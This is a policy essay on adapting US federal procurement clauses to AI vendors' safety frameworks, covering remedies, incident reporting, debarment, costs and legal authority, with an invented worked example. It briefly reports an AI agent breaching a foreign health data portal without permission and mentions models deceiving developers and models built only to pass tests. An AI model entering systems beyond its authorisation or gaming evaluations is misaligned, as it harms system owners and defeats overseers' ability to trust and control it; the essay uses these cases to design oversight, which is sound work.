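The contracting officer may treat it as a mitigating factor if the contractor had a compliance plan or awareness program at the time of the violation, was following its plan, and has taken remedial action, which may include compensating victims. It is an aggravating factor if the contractor failed to stop an alleged violation or enforce its plan after the contracting officer directed it to.

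These factors only guide the contracting officer's discretion, and a substantiated allegation does not automatically bring any particular penalty. When an inspector general's report supports an allegation, an agency official holds an administrative proceeding, lets the contractor respond, and decides whether the facts are proven. The contracting officer then considers the remedies.

Choosing a penalty can be hard. A 2019 report by the Defense Department's inspector general discussed a food-service contractor that underpaid its workers in Kuwait and kept their passports. Terminating the contract at once could have left troops without meals and migrant workers without jobs, possibly still in debt to their recruiters. Removing one manager would have been too little if the abuses were company practice. Suspending payments until the workers had their passports and money back would have addressed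 the harm more directly, but a contractor short of cash might then have missed the next payroll.

None of the seven remedies compensates the workers by itself. Repayment depends on what the contracting officer accepts as remedial action. A drafter could improve on this by stating what the contractor must correct before payments resume. An AI rule might require restoring a safeguard, deleting data that a model obtained improperly, and passing an independent retest.

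Some of these remedies would have little effect on an AI vendor. Withholding payment on a $1 license is pointless, and most software subscriptions have no award fee. The equivalent of removing an employee would be withdrawing one model version or turning off one feature, such as an agent's ability to browse outside systems. GSA's AI clause already lets the government suspend use at any time. A framework clause could also require the vendor to supply an earlier, safer version during the suspension, so that the agency can suspend use without stopping its work.

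### A disclosure duty for AI incidents

Most AI safety incidents involve neither fraud nor bribery. The ethics clause also defines an "agent" as an individual with authority to act for the organization, so a software agent does not qualify. The table compares the existing duty with one based on safety incidents.

| Event | Ethics clause | Incident-based duty |
|---|---|---|
| An employee bills an agency for hours nobody worked | Yes | No |
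| A vendor knowingly sends an agency false safety test results to win a contract | Yes | Yes |
| An outside hacker steals a model's weights | No | Yes |
| An AI agent enters another organization's system without permission | Usually no | Yes |
| Staff skip a promised safety test to meet a release date | Usually no | Yes, if the duty covers breaches of the framework |

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

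A clause like the ethics clause would probably not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion to a US agency. The software agent was not an individual, the intrusion may not have involved a US contract, and a prosecutor might struggle to show that any person intended it. California's SB 53 might not have required a report either. It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it defines such incidents mainly in terms of death, injury, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways.

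A duty to report incidents would avoid the argument about crime and intent. The vendor would have to report any case in which its model gained unauthorized access to a system, even if the harm was small. The duty should cover incidents anywhere that involve a model the government uses, because an agency would want to know that a model it uses had broken into a health portal abroad. The vendor should also have to notify the owner of the affected system, since a report to the US government would not necessarily reach a foreign government such as Australia's.

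Whether a deadline would have helped depends on when OpenAI recognized the breach. If it did so in June, a 72-hour limit like the one in GSA's clause would have brought a warning at least about two months earlier. If it first understood the logs in September, a limit that ran from discovery would have changed nothing, and the failure would have been in monitoring. A limit that ran from the event itself would punish companies for not reporting incidents they could not have known about. It would be better to start the clock when any employee or automated monitor flags a likely incident, and to require the developer to review its agents' logs at set intervals.

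The councils rejected a fixed deadline for disclosing fraud because a company needs time to find out what happened. For AI, a drafter can allow for that by requiring two reports. The vendor would send a short notice within 72 hours to identify the affected system and state whether the problem was continuing, then a fuller account within, say, 30 days. Similarly, the Pentagon's old voluntary program let a contractor make an initial disclosure and then take 60 days to complete its investigation.

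Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and a low threshold could overwhelm the agency with trivial reports. In 2008 the councils did not expect contractors to send inspectors general large numbers of trivial reports, and the defense counts suggest they were right. AI could be different because a developer may run millions of agent sessions a day, and automated monitors can flag many of them. The duty should therefore exclude blocked attempts and harmless errors, though developers could perhaps report a quarterly count of these so that officials can still see a trend. Reports should also go to people with technical skills, since an inspector general's staff know how to investigate false invoices but may not know whether a model's behavior is likely to recur.

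### Whether debarment is a credible threat

Debarment generally lasts no more than three years, and an agency head can still contract with a debarred company for a compelling reason. Existing contracts can usually continue. The councils stressed that exclusion is meant to protect the government from irresponsible contractors, not to punish them. Officials therefore have good legal grounds to spare a company that has reformed, and a practical reason to spare one they cannot replace.

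When GAO did its survey, 57 companies received more than half of the money spent on defense purchasing. Between 2005 and 2007, Air Force and Army debarment officials used agreements with two of these companies to approve changes to their ethics programs and police compliance. Such an agreement is a realistic model for a large AI vendor. It could require outside testing and regular reports for two years, with debarment if the vendor broke it.

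Frontier AI has even fewer suppliers, but they are easier to replace than the builders of a fighter jet. The order to stop using Anthropic's technology shows that the government can exclude a leading developer when others offer similar models. But the order followed a dispute over military use, so it does not show that the government would exclude a developer to enforce a safety framework. It also gives vendors reason to fear that officials will use exclusion to win other disputes. A debarment under a framework clause should therefore require a specific broken commitment and written findings.

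The threat is weaker in other situations. If every leading developer had skipped the same test, the government could hardly debar them all. An agency that had built its case files and software around one model might need a year to switch to another. And a developer that earns billions from private customers could lose its federal sales without much financial harm, though the public finding might worry banks and hospitals that use the same model.

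A debarred developer might also still be able to supply a downloadable model through a reseller. The FAR restricts contractors from giving larger subcontracts to debarred firms, but it exempts subcontracts for commercially available off-the-shelf items. A framework clause could close this gap by applying the exclusion to the model as well as the company.

Smaller penalties are more believable because officials can tolerate the consequences of using them. An agency could suspend one model for a week, refuse to buy the vendor's next release until an outside tester had examined it, or decline to renew a license. Even these penalties depend on having an alternative. An agency that keeps a second vendor's model tested and approved can impose them quickly, and the budget for any framework mandate should include the cost of keeping that model ready.

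## A worked clause for an AI vendor, and where the comparison fails

Suppose Larkfield, an invented AI developer, sells access to its best model, Lark 4, to a civilian agency that decides benefits appeals. The contract is worth $3 million a year and starts on October 1, 2027.

The clause below is an illustration that no agency has adopted or proposed, and it assumes a statute that expressly authorizes the certification. It adapts two clauses in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the trafficking clause and the ethics clause, *52.203-13 Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2021). The "Review Office" is a single technical office named in the contract, perhaps the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

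| Term (illustration only) | FAR wording it adapts | Recorded failure it is meant to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger.** This clause applies whenever the agency gains access to a model on the Review Office's published list, at any price and through any seller. A seller that did not develop the model must obtain the developer's written agreement to these terms. | Trafficking clause: covers work abroad whose value "exceeds $700,000" | On each of the 12 contracts GAO examined, an official considered the work low-risk |
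| **Elements.** The framework must name a responsible executive with access to the board, set measurable danger thresholds, state what the developer will do when a model crosses one, name who tests the models, and give the date of the last review. | Trafficking clause: the plan "must include, at a minimum", five parts | At least 11 of the 36 plans that auditors read lacked whole elements |
| **Delivery.** The Contractor must send the Review Office the full text 20 working days before award. The agency may not enter real data into the model until it accepts the framework. | Trafficking clause: supply the plan "upon request" | Officials had requested the plan on one of 12 contracts |
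| **Reviewer.** The Review Office must check the framework against the list of elements and report to the Contracting Officer within 15 working days. | None | None of 27 USAID files recorded a review |
| **Acceptance.** The Contracting Officer must accept or reject the framework in writing and set a date for correcting any gap. Acceptance means that the framework is complete, not that the model is safe. | None | On 14 of 16 State Department contracts, the contracting officer did not know whether anyone was monitoring for trafficking |
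| **Certification.** Before award and every year afterwards, the responsible executive must certify whether the developer has kept each commitment, and explain any lapse. | Trafficking clause: the contractor "has implemented a compliance plan" | One contractor's only evidence of a plan was its certification that it had one |
| **Updates.** The Contractor must send each revision 30 days before it takes effect and mark every weakened commitment. For models supplied to the agency, the old commitment stands until the Contracting Officer accepts the new one. | Trafficking clause: "maintain a compliance plan during the performance of the contract" | A defense contractor left its security score at 104 for almost a year after a consultant calculated −142 |
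| **Incidents.** The Contractor must send a short notice within 72 hours after an employee or automated monitor flags a likely safety incident or broken commitment, and a full account within 30 days. | Ethics clause: "timely disclose, in writing" | The Defense Department accepted only nine voluntary disclosures in 2008 |
| **Remedies.** After written notice and 15 working days to correct a problem, the Contracting Officer may suspend the model, require an earlier version, refuse new releases, withhold payment or end the contract. If the danger is immediate, suspension may be too. | Trafficking clause: seven remedies, up to debarment | Debarment officials at four agencies received no trafficking referrals under a 2022 law in two fiscal years |

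Some of this wording responds to complaints about GSA's AI clause. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the March draft gave a vendor no time to correct a problem before termination. The June draft required written notice first, but the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents smaller software companies, objected that it set no minimum time to make the correction, so the illustration sets 15 working days.

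The association also criticized the June draft's definition of a material change, which included any modification that "could affect" trustworthiness or security. Software companies may change their systems many times a day, and the group argued that reporting every change was technically infeasible. The update duty in the worked clause therefore covers changes to the developer's written commitments, which are much rarer than changes to its software.

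The trigger depends on when the agency gains access to a model, not on when it signs the contract. It therefore covers a language model that a company adds to a product the government has already bought, which was another of the association's questions. Open-weight models remain a gap, because a reseller may be hosting a model it downloaded and the developer may have no reason to sign anything. In that case the Review Office would have to test the model itself, or the agency would have to choose another model.

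### One contract year

Larkfield sends its framework at the start of September. The Review Office finds four of the five elements. The framework sets a threshold for models that could carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, but does not state what Larkfield would do if a model crossed it. The contracting officer receives a one-page report that identifies the gap, which she can act on without understanding the underlying tests.

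She awards the contract on time but withholds acceptance and gives Larkfield until October 29 to fill the gap. Until then, staff can try Lark 4 only on invented cases. Larkfield adds a promise to hold back any model that crosses the threshold until an outside tester confirms that its safeguards work. The officer accepts the framework in writing on November 5, and the agency starts using the model on real appeals.

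Suppose the contract contained a copy of the trafficking clause, with "safety framework" in place of "compliance plan" and a new list of elements. The copy would have to drop the test for work abroad to cover this purchase. Before award, Larkfield would give the officer a signed statement that it had implemented a framework. She could read the framework on the company's website, but nobody would have the job of comparing it with the list. The agency would probably begin using the model on October 1 without noticing the gap. If someone pointed it out later, the officer could direct Larkfield to fix it, as she can under the trafficking rules that the J. J. Keller Compliance Network reproduces.

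In March 2028 Larkfield is preparing to release Lark 5, which it expects to cross the cyberattack threshold. An outside test would take eight weeks and delay the planned May release. The company sends the Review Office a revised framework in which its own safety team, instead of an outside tester, confirms that the safeguards work. It marks the change as a weakened commitment.

The Review Office advises that Larkfield's staff are competent to run the tests, but that nobody outside the company would learn of a failure. The officer rejects the change for the agency's contract. Larkfield releases Lark 5 to its other customers in May, while the agency stays on Lark 4 until an outside tester finishes in July. The agency goes two months without the newest model, and Larkfield's other customers get no extra protection.

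Under the copied clause, the officer might never learn of the revision. California's SB 53 would require Larkfield to publish a material change and its justification within 30 days, but she would have no duty to look and no right to object, because the revised framework still contains every element. Lark 5 would replace Lark 4 in May. GSA's seven-day notice requirement might not help either, since it covers changes that weaken guardrails, and Larkfield has changed only who checks them.

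Before renewal in September, Larkfield's executive certifies that the company kept 21 of its 22 commitments. The exception was a quarterly check of which employees could access the model's weights, which Larkfield completed three weeks late and reported at the time. The officer accepts the lapse in writing and renews the contract. Under the copied clause, the executive would certify only that Larkfield had implemented a framework, and the officer would not learn about the late check.

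Larkfield is honest throughout this example. If a vendor weakened a commitment without marking the change, the Review Office could catch it by comparing the two versions. A false certification would be much harder for the officer to detect.

### What the reviews would cost

The Federal Register's *Information Collection; Combating Trafficking in Persons* (2024) estimated that 5,944 contractors submit 11,778 responses a year under the trafficking rule and spend 165,818 hours on them, about five-sixths of that time on recordkeeping. The estimate dates from when the threshold was $550,000. It covers only contractors' time, not that of the officials who would read the plans.

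A rough estimate for AI needs several assumptions, all of them guesses:

- Twelve frontier developers supply the government under 50 contracts each, 600 in total.
- A full framework review takes 120 hours, or three people for a week.
- Each developer revises its framework three times a year, and each revision takes 40 hours to review.
- Each developer's certification and incident notices take another 60 hours a year.
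- The contracting officer spends five hours a year on each contract's own paperwork, whoever does the review.

The review work comes to 300 hours a year for each developer. The table compares three ways of organizing it, counting 1,800 hours as one full-time job.

| Arrangement | Review hours | Contract paperwork | Total hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Review Office reviews each developer once | 3,600 | 3,000 | 6,600 | About 4 |
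| Every contracting officer does a full review | 180,000 | 3,000 | 183,000 | About 102 |
| Every contracting officer spends 10 hours on a checklist | 6,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 5 |

With central review, the office would receive about 60 frameworks, revisions and certifications a year, roughly one for every 200 responses under the trafficking rule. Even if the office's work took three times as long as assumed, it would total only 13,800 hours, or fewer than eight full-time jobs.

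If every contracting officer did a full review, the government would spend more time reading AI frameworks than all the contractors in the official estimate spend on trafficking paperwork. Agencies would not pay for that, so officers would skip the reviews or use a checklist. Even a checklist would take more time than central review, and it would involve no technical experts. Larkfield could also get 50 different answers about the same document.

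With central review, however, one mistake affects every contract, so the office should have a second person check each review and let contracting officers read the result. It would also need more than two full-time reviewers, even though the hours add up to only two jobs, because two people are unlikely to be experts in biology, cybersecurity and machine learning.

### Conditions that reach beyond the contract

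The trafficking clause mostly governs conduct on the job. It defines an employee as someone "directly engaged in the performance of work under the contract". The ethics control system covers all of a company's government contracts, but not its private sales. Larkfield's framework covers how the company develops models for every customer, so a federal condition on the framework could affect business unrelated to the agency.

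Congress has imposed a condition this broad before. The telecommunications ban in section 889 prevents agencies from contracting with a company that relies on the banned Chinese equipment, even if the company uses it only for private work.

A president acting without a new statute would normally rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act, which is meant to make federal purchasing economical and efficient. The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022) quotes the usual test from *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), which is whether there is "a sufficiently close nexus" between those goals and the president's program. Appeals courts have since disagreed about how much power the act gives the president.

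| Appeals court | Condition on contractors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. Circuit, 1979 | Wage and price standards | Upheld |
| Eleventh Circuit, 2022 | Covid-19 vaccination | Probably unlawful |
| Fifth Circuit, 2022 | Covid-19 vaccination | Probably unlawful |
| Tenth Circuit, 2024 | $15 minimum wage | Upheld |
| Ninth Circuit, 2024 | $15 minimum wage | Unlawful |
| Eleventh Circuit, 2026 | Union agreements on large construction projects | Upheld |

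Under the lenient approach, even an "attenuated link" may be enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors*, which predates the vaccine rulings. A critic writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation called the D.C. Circuit's standard "impossibly forgiving" because an order can survive even when it might well raise costs. The critic works for the legal group that represented the challenger in the Tenth Circuit case, but both sources describe the test as easy to meet.

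The Ninth Circuit rejected that approach. Holland & Knight (2024) explained that the court treated "economy and efficiency" as a statement of purpose that gives the president no power by itself. An order requiring a safety framework would have to rest on some other part of the act to survive in that circuit, even if it related closely to the purchase.

The vaccine cases show how far a condition can reach into a company. The order covered employees who worked on or in connection with a federal contract and, according to Judge Grant's opinion in the Eleventh Circuit, anyone who shared a workplace with them. The Fifth Circuit described the clause as covering contractors' "entire workforce", with limited exceptions.

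The Eleventh Circuit's later case (2026) concerned agreements that set labor terms for a particular construction project. Chief Judge William Pryor wrote that the president has broad discretion over procurement policy and that the order requiring these agreements had a close nexus to the ordinary management of labor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins 11th Cir. Case Defending Biden Project Labor Rule*. The ruling only partly supports a framework order, because the agreements concerned the work the government was buying.

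The best reply in the AI case is that the agency is buying a product of the developer's process. A truck maker's quality controls matter to the army even if the factory also supplies private customers. Similarly, Larkfield's tests and security affect whether Lark 4 is safe for the agency to use. The link is much weaker for a model the agency doesn't use.

An executive order should therefore cover the supplied model, the models that the developer builds it from, and the security around them. The example update term stays within that limit, since Larkfield could drop the outside test for its other customers. The limit makes the clause easier to defend in court but less useful to the public, because a criminal could misuse the copy of Lark 5 sold to private customers. A general law on AI developers would have to address that risk.

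### Disputed thresholds and scarce reviewers

Trafficking compliance plans cover conduct that is as wrong now as it was in 2015, such as confiscating a worker's passport. The FAR has twice raised the dollar threshold for requiring a plan since then, but the plan's five required parts have stayed the same. The comparison with AI fails here because experts still disagree about when a model becomes too dangerous to release, and fixed risk thresholds would soon be out of date.

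The illustrative clause avoids this by leaving the thresholds to the developer. But Larkfield could then set a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it and still pass the review. The Review Office could at least compare the thresholds of all 12 developers and publish the differences. A developer with a far weaker threshold than the others would then have to explain why, although the comparison would reveal little if all the thresholds were too weak.

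Vendors also need to know how the government will judge them. The Association for Competitive Technology wanted GSA to give contractors a general description of its tests at the start of the contract and then leave it unchanged. That is reasonable for a one-year contract, but over five years it would stop the government from testing for new dangers. The association accepted that publishing the exact tests could lead companies to build models just to pass them. The Review Office could announce the subjects of its tests each year, keep the questions secret, and give vendors time to respond to a new subject.

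The federal government will compete with other public bodies to hire the few people who can judge these tests. Crowell & Moring noted that New York's new enforcement unit is also meant to provide technical expertise for investigations. Central review makes the best use of a few experts, and the states could share its findings. Former employees of AI companies would be obvious recruits, but they should not review a company in which they still own shares.

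Reviewers also need to see the full framework. Under GSA's June draft, vendors did not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Protecting weights and code makes sense, since a reviewer rarely needs them to judge a framework. But if a framework clause copied the exception for trade secrets, a vendor could use it to withhold its security measures or test results. The clause should instead let the Review Office read the unredacted text under a duty of confidentiality.

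### When the government wants weaker safeguards

No federal agency openly asks a contractor to use forced labor. But an agency may want an AI model to do something the developer's framework forbids, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over "all lawful purposes" showed. Superiors could then press the official responsible for enforcing the framework to remove part of it.

GSA's final clause generally takes precedence over conflicting contractor policies, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A safety framework is a contractor policy, so if it conflicted with one of GSA's terms, the vendor might have to choose between breaching its contract and breaking a commitment that state law requires it to keep.

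The Association for Competitive Technology warned that officials could also change how they test a company's models because they disliked the way it had negotiated, and cited the Anthropic dispute as evidence that this was more than theoretical. That risk remains because the final clause described by Will lets the government choose which factors to test for.

A framework clause needs one more term to deal with this, barring the agency from requiring the vendor to break an accepted commitment or penalizing it for refusing. The term should allow exceptions, because some government work requires unusual access. For example, a team defending federal networks may need a model to analyze malware that it would refuse to discuss with the public. The vendor and a senior official could agree to each exception in writing, for named users and a fixed period, and send a copy to the inspector general.

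Putting the Review Office outside the buying agency would shield it from that agency's managers, but not from a president who wanted the safeguards removed. Even if a statute protected the term, the agency could let the contract expire and buy from a developer with a more permissive framework.

### Where AI is the easier case

The small number of developers is the biggest advantage, because one office can review them all. The same model usually goes to many agencies, so each review is useful to all those agencies.

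Most large developers already publish a framework, so the government can require them to deliver it before awarding a contract without forcing them to write something new. Because the frameworks are public, outsiders may also spot a weakened promise that the Review Office has missed.

An agency can also test some of what it is buying. The Review Office could run thousands of questions through Lark 4 from its own offices to check whether a promised safeguard blocks dangerous requests, and repeat the test after each update. These checks would not show whether Larkfield's staff had secured the weights or finished every test before release.
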